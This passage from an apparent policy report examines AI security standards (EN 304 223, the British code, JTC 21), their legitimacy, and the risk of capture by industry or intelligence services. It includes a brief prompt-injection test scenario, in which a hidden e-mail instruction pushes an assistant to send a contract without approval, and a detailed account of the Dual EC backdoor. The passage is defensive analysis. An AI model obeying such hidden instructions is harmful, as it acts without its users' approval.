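ETSI describes TS 104 216 as guidance on evaluating and validating AI systems in accordance with EN 304 223. An auditor could use it to decide what evidence to look for under each provision. techUK reported in January 2026 that it was still in development, so companies at first had the requirements without the accompanying guidance on how to assess them. ETSI lists it among the references that are not necessary for conformance, so a company can claim to meet EN 304 223 without using it.

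Getting from a standard to a test takes several steps. Käärik (2026), in slides for a testing conference, shows the sequence as base standard, test objectives, test purposes, test descriptions and executable tests. For the e-mail assistant, it might look like this:

1. The standard requires the system to withstand adversarial attacks.
2. The objective is to test attacks that arrive by e-mail.
3. The purpose is to find out whether a hidden instruction can make the assistant send a contract without approval.
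4. The description specifies the mailbox, the attacks, the number of attempts and the pass mark.
5. A program sends the e-mails and counts how many contracts get out.

Someone has to interpret the standard, and Käärik stresses that a test must be an independent check. If the assistant's developer decided what "withstand" meant and then tested for that, the result would show only that the product matched the developer's interpretation. This is a particular danger with provision 5.1.2-2, because its wording leaves almost everything to the test writers. A conformance document can reduce the danger by setting the same attacks and pass mark for everyone, although it will need regular updates as attackers change their methods.

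A test result can also go out of date when the system changes. ETSI (2026) considers point-in-time audits insufficient for AI systems that developers keep updating and retraining. Its specification TS 104 008 sets out a method for automated, continuous assessment. A company could apply the idea to prompt injection by repeating its tests whenever the model's provider releases a new version.

### Lasting principles or exact tests

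When ETSI (2025) published TS 104 223, the earlier version of the standard, it described the contents as both "high-level principles" and 72 "trackable" principles. "Trackable" is a weaker claim than "testable", because a company can record who dealt with each provision and when without finding out whether the measures work.

General principles stay useful for longer. The NCSC's 2023 advice to restrict the actions of AI components applies almost unchanged to today's agents, whereas a list of suspicious phrases from 2023 would be of little use. In an invented example in ETSI's guide, attackers start using emoticons to get around a chatbot's safety measures, and the company develops new safeguards. If a standard had prescribed the old safeguards, companies might have had to keep them until the next edition.

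Because the requirements are general, a customer can't tell from a claim of conformity how well an assistant withstands attacks. BSI's AIC4 reports have the same drawback. An auditor who wanted to fail an assistant that leaks contracts easily would have no number to cite. General requirements can be made measurable, as BSI has shown for training data with QUAIDAL's metrics, but this takes a lot of work.

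The objection is strongest against provisions that demand a result, such as withstanding attacks. A provision about how to build the system can be lasting and testable. For example, a standard could require ordinary software outside the model to block certain actions until a person approves them. An auditor could check this, and new attacks would not make it outdated because it does not depend on how an attack works. The NCSC's advice on fail-safes came close to such a provision, so DSIT gave up something useful when it dropped fail-safes from the code.

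ETSI could put the attacks and pass marks in technical specifications such as TS 104 216, which its committee can revise without another vote by the national bodies. The general provisions could then stay the same while the tests changed every year.

ETSI has promised "more prescriptive specifications" for generative AI, where necessary, in a forthcoming technical report, TR 104 159. The report is due to cover deepfakes, misinformation, disinformation, confidentiality and copyright. ETSI did not list prompt injection, though it may come up under confidentiality. ETSI's existing guide is also a technical report and contains no "shall" provisions. If TR 104 159 follows the same pattern, a company could ignore it and still claim to meet EN 304 223.

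## Who had a say and to whom the authors answer

Whoever writes a security text decides, for example, whether a company needs a fail-safe, and most of the people affected have no say. Political scientists call an authority legitimate if people have good reason to accept its decisions even when they disagree with them. The cybersecurity agencies answer to elected governments but explain few of their choices. The formal standards bodies let more people object, but they keep much of the drafting secret and often charge for the finished text.

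### Three sources of legitimacy

The political scientist Fritz Scharpf described two sources of legitimacy. Input legitimacy comes from people taking part in a decision, in person or through elected representatives, and output legitimacy comes from results that serve them well. Vivien Schmidt, in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, added throughput legitimacy, which depends on how accountable, transparent and open to consultation the decision-making process is.

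A text can have one kind of legitimacy and lack the others. A few engineers could write excellent advice on AI agents in private, and a large committee could vote for years and still produce a useless standard. Schmidt (2019) argues in *Is there a deficit of throughput legitimacy in the EU?* that throughput legitimacy is indispensable but cannot replace the other two. An agency that consults well therefore still needs a democratic mandate and an effective text.

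The attacks a document has prevented are hard to count, so people debating AI guidance have to rely more on who wrote it and how.

### The WTO's six principles

The World Trade Organization (WTO) has a more practical yardstick. Its agreement on technical barriers to trade obliges governments to use international standards as a basis for regulation, but leaves them some choice about which standard to use and how, according to Wijkström and McDaniels (2013), in *International standards and the WTO TBT Agreement*. Governments therefore care which texts count as international standards. In 2000 the committee responsible for the agreement adopted six principles for making them, reprinted in the WTO's *TBT Committee decisions and recommendations since 1 January 1995* (2017):

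- Transparency: the standards body announces a project early, makes the draft available and gives people enough time to comment in writing.
- Openness: the relevant bodies of all WTO members can take part at every stage, from the first proposal to the vote.
- Impartiality and consensus: the process favours no supplier, country or region, and the drafters try to reconcile conflicting views.
- Effectiveness and relevance: the standard meets real needs, keeps up with technology and, where possible, prescribes a result rather than a design.
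- Coherence: standards bodies avoid duplicating or contradicting each other's work.
- Development dimension: standards bodies look for practical ways to help developing countries take part.

Weiss (2016), writing for the US standards organisation ASTM, stresses that the decision treats the process, rather than the name of the body, as the critical element. An agency could therefore pass the test, and a standards organisation could fail it. The test is demanding for a text such as A5, which BSI wrote for a German audience, and fairer for EN 304 223, which the British government and ETSI call a global standard.

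The scores below are rough judgements. "No" includes cases where the authors have published no sign of meeting the principle.

| Principle | 2023 guidelines | British code | EN 304 223 | A5 draft | G7 list | JTC 21's standards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | No: no public draft | Yes: public draft, summary of comments, reasons | Yes: public enquiry in each country | Partly: public draft, in German only | No: only an outline beforehand | Yes: public enquiry in each country |
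| Openness | No: no open call for contributors | Partly: anyone could comment | Partly: companies worldwide can join the committee, European bodies vote | Partly: anyone could comment | No: G7 agencies and the Commission | Partly: 34 countries can vote |
| Impartiality and consensus | No: outside contributors from two countries | No: DSIT decided alone | Partly: a vote, but on a nearly finished British text | No: BSI decides alone | Partly: consensus among members only | Yes, within Europe: answers to comments, then a vote |
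| Effectiveness and relevance | Partly: lasting advice, but vague | Partly: firmer wording, few tests | Partly: same provisions as the code | Too early to judge | Partly: useful fields, some poorly defined | Partly: detailed, but late |
| Coherence | Yes: many agencies behind one text | Partly: a separate national code, but aligned with ETSI | Partly: overlaps with prEN 18282 | Partly: own criteria, international audit method | Partly: builds on SBOMs, no mapping to file formats | Partly: borrows from ISO, overlaps with EN 304 223 |
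| Development dimension | Partly: Chile and Nigeria signed | No | No | No | No | No |
| Is the text free? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only on request, once cited |

EN 304 223 is the hardest to score on impartiality. ETSI gives national standards bodies access to all its drafts (ETSI, 2026), so they could have objected before the formal enquiry began. But ETSI had already published almost the same text as a technical specification, so a country that wanted a different structure would have had to persuade other countries to start again.

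The fourth principle is also a poor fit for AI security. The WTO committee prefers standards that prescribe a result, but a requirement that a system withstand attacks is much harder to audit than a rule about how to build it.

### What speaks for the agencies

An agency gets its democratic mandate through a minister. Voters can replace the government, and members of parliament can question it between elections. For example, Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, put his name to DSIT's response to its consultation and presented it to Parliament, but no minister answers for a provision that an ETSI committee wrote.

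This argument is weaker for joint texts. Suppose the advice to use AI agents only for low-risk tasks turned out to be a mistake. An Australian member of parliament could question the responsible minister, who could reply that five other agencies had agreed to it. No parliament could make all six agencies change the text.

The agencies also see real attacks. The NCSC helps victims of serious incidents and can use GCHQ's intelligence, whereas a standards committee learns only what its members choose to reveal. This is a strong argument for letting agencies write advice on ordinary break-ins, but it was weaker for AI when DSIT drafted its code, because most of the attacks in DSIT's own risk assessment were demonstrations. The companies that run the large models may well see more attacks on AI than any agency. If an agency relies on secret evidence, outsiders cannot check whether it supports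 the advice.

The agencies' clearest advantage is that everything they have published on AI is free. A start-up in Nairobi can read all of it, and this access helps developing countries more than most of the formal procedures do.

### What outsiders cannot find out

Nobody outside the agencies votes on their guidance, so published reasons are the main check on it. The agencies published hardly any for the 2023 guidelines. DSIT did much better with the British code, explaining its changes principle by principle. But some of its reasons lack detail. For example, it deleted the first provision of the draft "to reflect feedback" without saying what the feedback was or who sent it.

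DSIT's summary also makes it hard to see how much support an idea had. Between 27 and 65 respondents answered each of the open questions, and DSIT called a theme "frequently cited" if at least 15% of them mentioned it, so five respondents were enough on a question with 27 answers. DSIT acknowledged that many themes came from a small number of responses. It then tested the revised code with unnamed "close stakeholders" in industry and government, so the public had no chance to comment on the version DSIT was about to publish.

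#### Freedom of information

A journalist might ask DSIT for its correspondence with the NCSC to find out why it dropped the agency's advice on fail-safes. But section 23 of the *Freedom of Information Act 2000* exempts information that comes directly or indirectly from certain security bodies, or that relates to them. These bodies include GCHQ, and the NCSC is part of GCHQ.

According to *Section 23*, guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office, DSIT could use this exemption without showing that releasing the correspondence would do any harm. Nobody would weigh the public interest in an answer, except for old records in the national archives. The exemption would also cover NCSC comments that another ministry had passed on. A minister can sign a certificate that counts as conclusive proof that the exemption applies.

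Despite the exemption, DSIT would have to consider whether it could separate out material only remotely connected to the NCSC, such as DSIT's own analysis of what companies had written. It could release that analysis unless another exemption applied. The NCSC can also choose to publish its reasons.

This kind of secrecy makes sense for intelligence work but fits public advice badly, because the exemption depends on where information comes from, not on how sensitive it is. Every page of the NCSC's slides about the British code carries a notice that the information is exempt, even the page that lists the 13 principles published on the government's website.

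#### Missing voices

The 2023 guidelines list no consumer or civil-liberties group among their contributors. Such groups can matter even for technical provisions. If one had taken part, it would probably have objected when DSIT dropped the phrase about privacy from its provision on logging. DSIT did consult the Information Commissioner's Office, but a regulator's private advice to the government does not replace a critic who can object in public.

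Companies had much better access to the drafting.

### Taking part in JTC 21

Critics can gain a vote in JTC 21, but doing so takes time and money. In a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the European Commission said that organisations representing consumers, workers, small firms and the environment still struggle with long projects, the cost of taking part and a lack of expertise.

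The EU pays four such organisations to take part in standards work. On average, the consumer body ANEC receives €1.37 million a year, the environmental coalition ECOS €833,000 and the trade union confederation ETUC €366,000. Small Business Standards (SBS), which represents small firms, receives €1.65 million. The total of about €4.2 million has to cover every field they work in, including toys and machinery as well as AI.

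The funding has given these groups some influence. SBS leads the working group that wrote EN 18286, the standard on quality management, and ANEC has experts in all of JTC 21's working groups. ETUC leads a task group on inclusiveness and publishes a newsletter that keeps outsiders informed, although it is not an official account of the committee's position. ECOS mostly follows the work. None of the cybersecurity agencies has a comparable arrangement for its AI guidance.

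It is much harder to find out who the other experts work for. JTC 21's internal platform shows which national body appointed each expert, but not the expert's employer or clients. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025 that a few large companies dominated the work. The European Commission replied that it had no official statistics, but cited a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil-society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts.

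That figure does not settle the dispute, because "independents" may include consultants with clients in the industry, and a count of experts does not show who writes the text. The Commission also considers it reasonable for companies to play a central part, because they have the technical knowledge and will have to use the standards.

JTC 21's working papers are also closed to the public. The Commission argued that it must refuse requests for minutes and experts' contributions because releasing them would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests. It also said it did not receive the minutes directly, although five officials in its AI Office have access to the committee's folders. The journalist who could not get the NCSC's comments faced a different obstacle, a British rule made for intelligence agencies.

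In April 2026, the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, wrote that important issues remained after the Commission's answers, particularly the transparency of the process. In the letter, published as the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she asked what legal means the Commission had to make the standards bodies more open. She closed the case on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration, according to the case record published with the reply of the European Commission (2026). The finding covers only the Commission because CEN and CENELEC are private organisations outside her authority.

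### Paid texts and the Public.Resource.Org ruling

National standards bodies sell the standards that CEN and CENELEC produce, and the income helps pay for the system. In 2018, two non-profits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the European Commission for copies of four harmonised standards supporting EU rules on toys and chemicals. According to Verfassungsblog (2024), the Commission refused because the standards were under copyright and it saw no overriding public interest in releasing them.

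The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, decided in favour of the two organisations on 5 March 2024. It held that a harmonised standard cited in the Official Journal has legal effects and therefore forms part of EU law. Under the rule of law, people must be able to read the law without paying for it, so the Court found an overriding public interest in disclosing the standards. Kanevskaia, in *Is it really all about the money?*, calls the decision a landmark.

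The two sides disagreed about how far the court ruling went. According to Euronews' *Court ruling casts doubt on bloc's standards bodies funding* (2024), CEN and CENELEC said harmonised standards were still under copyright, which could limit what readers may do with their copies. An auditor might then be able to read a standard for free but not paste its clauses into a checklist for sale. The non-profits' lawyers thought the ruling would stop national bodies from selling harmonised standards and require a "full reset" of the European system.

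A second judgment, on 21 April 2026, dealt with ISO standards. A Dutch foundation wanted to check whether filter cigarettes met EU limits, but the directive referred to ISO measurement methods that the EU had not published. The Court of Justice of the European Union said in a press release, *Harmful substances emitted by filter cigarettes* (2026), that access to such standards must be general, effective, free of charge and non-discriminatory, and that the EU must bear the cost. CEN and CENELEC (2026) welcomed the judgment and stressed that it left copyright untouched.

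For AI, the right to free access now covers EN 18286, which the Commission cited in October 2026. It will not cover the draft cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, until the Commission cites that too, because a draft has no legal effect. The rulings do not apply to ISO/IEC 27090 unless an EU law refers to it. Since the right begins only after a standard's text is finished, people who want to change the text have to rely on the public enquiry.

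Free access also leaves a gap in the standards bodies' budgets. *The end of the “paywall” for standards?*, an article from KAN, a German commission on workplace safety and standards, reports that other European countries are turning to public funding or certification, while DIN is looking to AI and data services. If a national body instead charged its committee members more, everyone could read the standards but fewer small organisations could afford to help write them. Public funding avoids this problem, but certification income creates another, because a body that sells certificates gains from standards that make companies want certification.

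At a March 2026 hearing of the EU's economic and social committee, the Commission official Guillaume Roty said that a revised standardisation regulation should speed up the work, improve participation and put the Court's rulings into practice, according to the committee's summary (EESC, 2026). KAN's *Another Roadmap for the Revision of the Standardization Regulation Takes Shape* reported in mid-2026 that the Commission intended to present its proposal by the end of September. Speed and participation conflict, as CEN-CENELEC found when it tried to finish the late AI standards in small groups.

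### When a voluntary text becomes binding

A voluntary text needs less legitimacy than a binding one. A company that thinks the British code is wrong can ignore it without being fined, so the NCSC and DSIT did not need a vote before offering their advice.

Mainly companies are free to ignore voluntary guidance. An employee whose actions a system logs, or a patient whose hospital has bought a badly protected chatbot, has no such choice. Agencies that write this guidance should therefore at least publish their reasons and invite criticism, even if an urgent threat means they have to do so after the guidance is published.

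Much more consultation is necessary when someone makes the text binding. Earlier consultations are weak evidence of consent, because people have little reason to comment on something they can ignore. If BSI, for example, proposed criteria from A5 for the joint specifications that German inspectors will use, a foreign software company that had ignored a voluntary draft in German would gain a good reason to object. BSI and the Federal Network Agency should then ask for comments again and be willing to change the criteria.

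The vote on EN 304 223 took place when the text was nearly finished, which was acceptable for a voluntary standard. If a law were to require companies to follow it, lawmakers should first hold a fuller consultation that reopens disputed points such as fail-safes and privacy in logs.

The same applies if the Commission adopts common specifications in place of missing standards, since the agencies' texts would be an obvious source. The National Board of Trade Sweden's *Common Specifications* recommends using such specifications only in exceptional cases, with clearer safeguards for transparency, inclusiveness and legitimacy during drafting.

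BSI can already change German ministries' duties by publishing a new edition of IT-Grundschutz. This is defensible within a government, because ministries can complain to each other. A law that automatically bound private companies to each new edition would give BSI a power that parliament could no longer easily control. It would be better for such a law to name a particular edition or require a public consultation before each new one takes effect.

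Foreign companies may get another chance to object, because governments notify many draft technical regulations to the WTO, whose committee recommends allowing 60 days for comments. A government that could not wait that long could make an agency's text binding for a year and hold the consultation during that year. The rule would then lapse unless parliament renewed it.

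## Capture by industry and by the security services

Cybersecurity agencies need AI companies' knowledge to write useful guidance, and some belong to intelligence services. Both facts create a risk of capture, the steady shift of public rules away from the public interest. A few provisions of EN 304 223 suit AI developers, but there is no proof that developers obtained them. There is much stronger evidence that the NSA weakened an earlier standard for generating the random numbers used in encryption.

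### Stigler's theory and the need for information

Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* in 1971 that as a rule "regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. The article became the classic statement of regulatory capture, although it never uses that phrase, according to Carrigan and Coglianese in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*.

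His explanation depends on who has a reason to organise. Suppose a rule costs each of a million customers €1 a year and earns five companies €200,000 each. Hardly any customer will spend an afternoon fighting it, but each company can afford a lobbyist. ProMarket (2021) summarises the argument as a compact group of producers facing consumers who are neither informed nor organised.

Stigler's examples include the weight limits that American states set for lorries in the early 1930s. Texas and Louisiana allowed a payload of 14,000 pounds on lorries that served only one railway station, but 7,000 pounds on those that served two or more and so competed with the railways. A heavy lorry damages the road either way, so the difference makes sense only as protection for the railways.

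Stigler expected every industry with enough political power to try to keep out new rivals, so rules shaped by capture can be strict. A large AI developer might welcome an expensive compulsory audit because a start-up could not afford it. A company's support for a strict rule is therefore poor evidence that the rule serves the public.

Later writers described a form of capture that does not require lobbying. Nolan McCarty, in the chapter "Complexity, Capacity, and Capture" (2014), argued that regulators of technically complex industries depend on those industries for information. An agency that has never trained a large model has to ask companies with that experience which defences are practical. Even if the companies answer honestly, they may describe what they already do as good practice.

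Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties took part in standards work for a long time. In Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025), he explains that drafting often starts with an empty page and a call for contributions, so participants who already have an internal policy can frame the standard.

### A test for capture

People accuse regulators of capture far more often than they prove it. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, therefore proposed a stricter standard. They define capture as regulation that is "consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest" and towards the regulated industry's interest, through the industry's own intent and action. Anyone who alleges it should do three things:

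1. State what the public interest requires, in a form that others could show to be wrong.
2. Show that the rule moved away from it and towards the industry's interest.
3. Show that the industry sought this change, and that its efforts plausibly caused a good part of it.

It isn't enough to find that an industry benefits. Almost every rule benefits somebody, so anyone who looks for winners will find them.

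Carpenter and Moss also show that some famous evidence of capture is weak. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, wrote to a railway president advising him not to seek repeal of the law that created America's railway regulator, because the railways could make the regulator useful to them. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof of capture, but it contains only one interested lawyer's prediction and doesn't show how the regulator later behaved.

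A list of contributors is even weaker evidence of capture. The NCSC's credits for the 2023 guidelines show that eight AI developers had access to the drafting, but not what any of them asked for, whether the NCSC agreed, or whether the public would have been better off if it had refused. A company on the list may have argued unsuccessfully for a stricter text.

Capture also comes in degrees. Carpenter and Moss call it strong if the public would be better off without the rule or with a complete replacement, and weak if the rule still does more good than harm but less good than it could. They wrote about regulation, so their definition fits voluntary guidance only loosely. A company can ignore bad guidance, but captured guidance can still do harm by reassuring customers about an insecure system.

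### Company sources and company duties in EN 304 223

ETSI lists 25 references in EN 304 223. Google, Cisco, Amazon, OpenAI and Nvidia each wrote one of them, and IBM wrote another with the World Economic Forum. Governments and public agencies produced 11. The NCSC's guidelines appear under seven of the 13 principles, Cisco's document under five and OpenAI's under one. No company's document appears under the supply chain principle, which is one of the strictest.

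An organisation can conform to the standard without following any of these references. They suggest that the drafters had read the companies' documents, but not that any provision came from those documents. To show that one did, someone would have to find a company's idea or wording in a provision and trace it through the drafts.

The division of work between developers and system operators is a better place to look for capture. Carpenter suggested in ProMarket that the public interest can be read from the laws a regulator applies. The British code has no law behind it, but the NCSC's 2023 advice that providers should take responsibility for their customers' security is a reasonable substitute.

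EN 304 223 does not simply push the work onto customers. About ten of its requirements fall on developers alone and about nine on system operators alone, while most of the others apply to both. The imbalance lies in what developers have to hand over:

| Subject | Developer | System operator |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation | Must document the system's design; should share this | Must justify in writing the use of poorly documented components |
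| Testing | Must test before release; should share the findings | Must test before deployment, with the developer's support |
| Security updates | Must provide them where possible | Must pass them on to end-users |
| Changes to a model | Should help the operator evaluate them | Must tell end-users before updating |

A developer that sells a hospital a diagnostic model can keep the model's design documents and test findings to itself and still claim to meet the standard, because the standard only recommends sharing them. The hospital then has to test the system without them, and may have to explain in writing why it chose a model it knows so little about.

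Other provisions reduce the problem. Developers must tell system operators about threats they cannot resolve themselves, and give them the information they need to guide end-users. The standard also counts anyone who adapts a model as a developer, so a hospital that fine-tunes one takes on developers' duties. But the rules on sharing fall short of the NCSC's position, and DSIT had already moved three duties from developers to system operators after its consultation. The second part of the test is therefore partly met.

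Some respondents told DSIT that its testing provisions were too prescriptive, and DSIT loosened them. It did not say who these respondents were, so the evidence does not establish that industry was behind the change. There are also innocent explanations, such as a hospital's direct contact with the doctors who use the system. DSIT could help settle this by publishing the responses of every company that consents.

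Industry also lost some arguments. Most of techUK's contributing members opposed a new code, and techUK (2024) wanted the government to encourage the use of existing standards before looking for gaps. DSIT went ahead with the code anyway and made some provisions stricter.

These defeats make it unlikely that industry controlled the process, but it may still have influenced the details. An industry that fails to prevent a code can still get its way on how compliance is tested. The evidence supports only a suspicion of weak capture in the provisions on testing and sharing.

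### Three industry groups

AI companies also work on security through joint organisations. If several companies agree on a text before an agency starts drafting, the agency may mistake their shared view for a neutral account of the state of the art.

The Coalition for Secure AI began in July 2024 as a project of OASIS Open, a non-profit that develops technical standards. Its founding sponsors included Google, IBM, Intel, Microsoft, Nvidia, PayPal, Amazon, Anthropic, Cisco and OpenAI, and sponsors' fees help pay for its work. The coalition publishes guidance and tools on subjects such as the AI supply chain. It began eight months after the 2023 guidelines and two months after DSIT's draft code, so it cannot have shaped either. ETSI does not cite the coalition in EN 304 223, but it does cite documents by several of the sponsors.

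Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The Forum, which its members fund, works on the safety and security of the most advanced models. All four founders contributed to the 2023 guidelines, but the NCSC credited them separately and did not mention the Forum. They may have agreed on a common position beforehand, but there is no public record of one.

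OWASP has by far the best-documented influence and is also the most open of the three. Anyone can contribute to its projects, and its income comes from members, sponsors and events. ETSI cites OWASP's AI Exchange more often than any other source, and a co-leader of another OWASP project led work on the British implementation guide. The AI Exchange also reports that it has supplied material for ISO/IEC 27090 and prEN 18282.

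Many OWASP volunteers work for companies that sell security testing or advice, so they may gain when a standard calls for more of either. The TÜV companies have the same interest in audits. AI developers have a different interest because they have to pay for the tests, and an agency that hears from both groups has some protection against capture by either. But neither group has much reason to ask whether a test is worth its cost to a small customer.

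### How the NSA weakened a random number generator

An intelligence agency may want a standard to contain a flaw that only it can use. The best-known example is Dual EC DRBG, a method of generating the random numbers that computers use to create secret encryption keys. Anyone who can predict the numbers can work out the keys and read messages encrypted with them.

#### The flaw

Dual EC uses two fixed points, *P* and *Q*, on an elliptic curve, a type of curve on which points can be added together. It is easy to multiply a point by a large number, but practically impossible to work out the number from the result. The generator keeps a secret number, *s*, and works like this:

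1. It multiplies *P* by *s*. The horizontal coordinate of the result becomes the new secret number, *t*.
2. It multiplies *Q* by *t* and takes the horizontal coordinate of that result. In the usual version this has 256 bits. The generator drops 16 of them and outputs the other 240.

An ordinary attacker who sees the output cannot work back to *t*. But suppose the designer secretly picked a number *d* and chose the points so that *P* = *dQ*. Trying all 65,536 combinations of the missing 16 bits gives the designer a list of candidates for the point *tQ*. Multiplying the right candidate by *d* gives *d*(*tQ*) = *t*(*dQ*) = *tP*, whose horizontal coordinate is the generator's next secret number. A little more output shows which candidate was right, and from then on the designer can predict everything the generator produces.

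The attack can work on ordinary internet traffic, because a server often sends some random numbers openly before it uses the same generator to create a secret key.

#### How it passed NIST and ISO

ISO included Dual EC in a standard in 2005, and NIST followed in 2006. Both published *P* and *Q* without a convincing explanation of where they came from. In 2007 Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft showed that whoever had chosen the points could know *d*, though they did not accuse anyone of knowing it. NIST kept Dual EC for another six years, even though it was also much slower than the alternatives.

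In September 2013 Perlroth, Larson and Shane reported in *The New York Times* that, according to memos leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden, the NSA had written the Dual EC standard, eventually become its sole editor and pushed it at ISO. That December, Menn reported for Reuters that the security company RSA had received $10 million under a contract that made Dual EC the default in one of its products. RSA denied that it had knowingly weakened the product.

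Nobody has published *d*, and the NSA has not admitted choosing the points to create a back door. Even so, this case comes closer to meeting Carpenter and Moss's test than any other in this section. The public needed numbers that nobody could predict, the standard allowed someone to predict them, and the leaked memos are evidence of intent. The standard served an intelligence agency rather than an industry, but Carpenter and Moss accept that groups other than industry can capture a rule.

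Others could also exploit the flaw. In 2015 the network equipment maker Juniper disclosed unauthorised code in its firewalls. Researchers found that someone had replaced Juniper's *Q* with a different one, which could have let the intruder decrypt traffic.

ISO's formal procedure did not prevent any of this. National bodies voted for the text, but few of their experts could question an unexplained pair of numbers supplied by the NSA, the world's largest employer of mathematicians. Outside researchers found the problem because the method was public.

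#### What changed afterwards

NIST advised against using Dual EC in September 2013 and removed it from the final revision of its standard in 2015. A panel of outside experts told NIST in 2014 to hire more cryptographers so that it would depend less on the NSA. NIST then published principles for developing cryptographic standards, including openness and transparency. It still consults the NSA, but it held an open competition for its next major encryption standards, which are meant to withstand quantum computers. Researchers from around the world attacked each other's proposals during the competition.

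ISO's experts became more suspicious too. When the NSA proposed two new encryption methods, Simon and Speck, delegates from several allied countries, including Germany and Japan, asked for better explanations of the design. SC 27, the committee that later produced ISO/IEC 27090, dropped both methods in 2018.

Agency guidance on AI is mostly plain-language advice, which cannot conceal a hidden number like *d*. An intelligence agency could more easily weaken the guidance by leaving something out. If the agency knew of an attack on language models it wanted to keep using, it could help write a list of conformance tests that omitted the attack. Every model might then pass the tests and still be vulnerable to it. There is no evidence that this has happened, but readers could not detect such an omission from the text.

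The best protection is outside researchers who can examine both the text and the systems, an approach that worked for Dual EC. Putting ordinary software between a model and its riskiest actions would also help.

### The removal of BSI's president

In Germany, the case of Arne Schönbohm involved worries about both industry and intelligence services. The facts come mainly from *Erfolgreicher Eilantrag wegen Berichterstattung über angebliche Kontakte zu russischen Geheimdienstkreisen* (2026), a judgment of Munich's higher regional court (OLG München).

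Arne Schönbohm co-founded the Cyber-Sicherheitsrat Deutschland (Bundesregierung, *Abberufung des Präsidenten des Bundesamtes für Sicherheit in der Informationstechnik Arne Schönbohm*) in 2012 and was its first chairman. It is a private association, though its name suggests an official council. He left it in 2016 to become president of the BSI. In 2020 the association admitted a security company whose Russian parent had been founded by a former member of the KGB.

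On 7 October 2022 a satirical programme on the public broadcaster ZDF linked Schönbohm to the association and its Russian member. Eleven days later the interior minister, Nancy Faeser, barred him from carrying out his duties. According to the Bundestag, her ministry told a parliamentary committee that media accusations had damaged public trust in his neutrality. In January 2023 the ministry moved him from his post to head the federal academy for public administration, so he remained a civil servant.

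The later findings were largely in his favour:

- **The ministry.** In April 2023 it announced that the public accusations were unfounded and that it would not open disciplinary proceedings.
- **The courts in Munich.** A regional court banned four statements by ZDF in December 2024. It found that some of them could reasonably be understood to mean that he had knowingly been in contact with Russian intelligence, which was untrue. The higher court upheld the ban in June 2026 but awarded him no damages.
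- **The administrative court in Cologne.** It dismissed his claim against the ministry. In heise online's *Ex-BSI chief Schönbohm fails with lawsuit against Federal Ministry of Interior*, the court is reported to have indicated that the ministry had not protected him adequately, but that ZDF had caused the harm.

Germany's federal government confirmed in August 2026 that the ministry's internal inquiry was still under way when Faeser suspended him (Bundesregierung, 2026). It argued that a suspension does not require wrongdoing, and it does not plan to compensate him.

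The regional court let ZDF keep one criticism, that the head of Germany's cybersecurity was endangering it, as an opinion based partly on facts. Schönbohm had attended the association's events while he was BSI president, which the court saw as a lack of distance. He replied that he had told BSI's staff to keep away from the association, and that the ministry had approved his appearance at the association's anniversary.

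The dispute was about his contacts and not about anything BSI had written, so the case is not evidence of capture. It does show how quickly a ministry can remove an agency's head for appearing partial. A future president may therefore keep more distance from lobbyists, but may also hesitate to publish something the minister dislikes.

### Companies in JTC 21

The formal bodies have the same problem of dependence on industry, and they publish less about who takes part. Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn and other public sources for people who claimed to work in JTC 21, the committee that writes the standards for the AI Act. It found 143:

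| Background | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Other | 29 | 20% |

The list is incomplete, since the European Commission put the number of experts at more than 200. It may also overrepresent people who mention the committee online to impress clients. More than half of the company representatives worked for European companies and nearly a quarter for American ones. Microsoft and IBM each had four current employees on the list.

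Corporate Europe Observatory reaches its 55% majority by counting companies and consultancies together. The European Commission cites a questionnaire in which companies were in the minority. Both could be right if the consultants described themselves as independent in the questionnaire, since companies alone would make up only 38%. The disagreement would then be about whether consultants represent industry.

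Head counts also don't show how the work is done. A company with offices in several countries can join several national delegations. Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three. One anonymous expert told Corporate Europe Observatory of people from seven countries who voiced very similar opinions and turned out to have the same line manager. An officer in one national committee estimated that about 20 people follow the work and at most five write the standards.

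JTC 21 has also resisted pressure from industry. According to an expert on the committee, large American technology companies pushed for ISO/IEC 42001, which a Microsoft employee had edited, to serve as the quality management standard for the AI Act. ISO/IEC 42001 mainly addresses risks to the organisation, whereas the Act addresses risks to people's health, safety and rights, so a company following the standard could have weighed harm to people against its own profits.

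In this case the public interest is written into law, and there is testimony that industry tried to depart from it, but the attempt failed. JTC 21 wrote EN 18286 instead of adopting the ISO text, which the Commission also judged unsuitable. The dispute still caused a delay of more than a year, which may have suited companies that preferred no European standard.

Corporate Europe Observatory also found several experts who had worked on AI for NATO, national armed forces or intelligence services. The committee's chair at the time, Sebastian Hallensleben, could not recall any instance of a military agenda. After Dual EC, such ties are a good reason for experts to disclose their employers, but they are not evidence that anyone has manipulated a standard.

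The Commission rejected a proposal to apply the conflict-of-interest rules for its own expert groups to JTC 21, because the rules would exclude every company that provides AI systems. That is a fair objection to banning those companies' experts, but not to naming the experts' employers and clients. In her decision of November 2026, summarised in *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the European Ombudsman encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more transparency.

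### Who may decide on requested standards

The EU has limited companies' power over some final decisions. Under European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2480* (2022), only representatives of national standards bodies may take three kinds of decision on standards that the Commission requests:

- whether to accept or refuse the request
- whether to start the new projects needed to fulfil it
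- whether to adopt, revise or withdraw a standard

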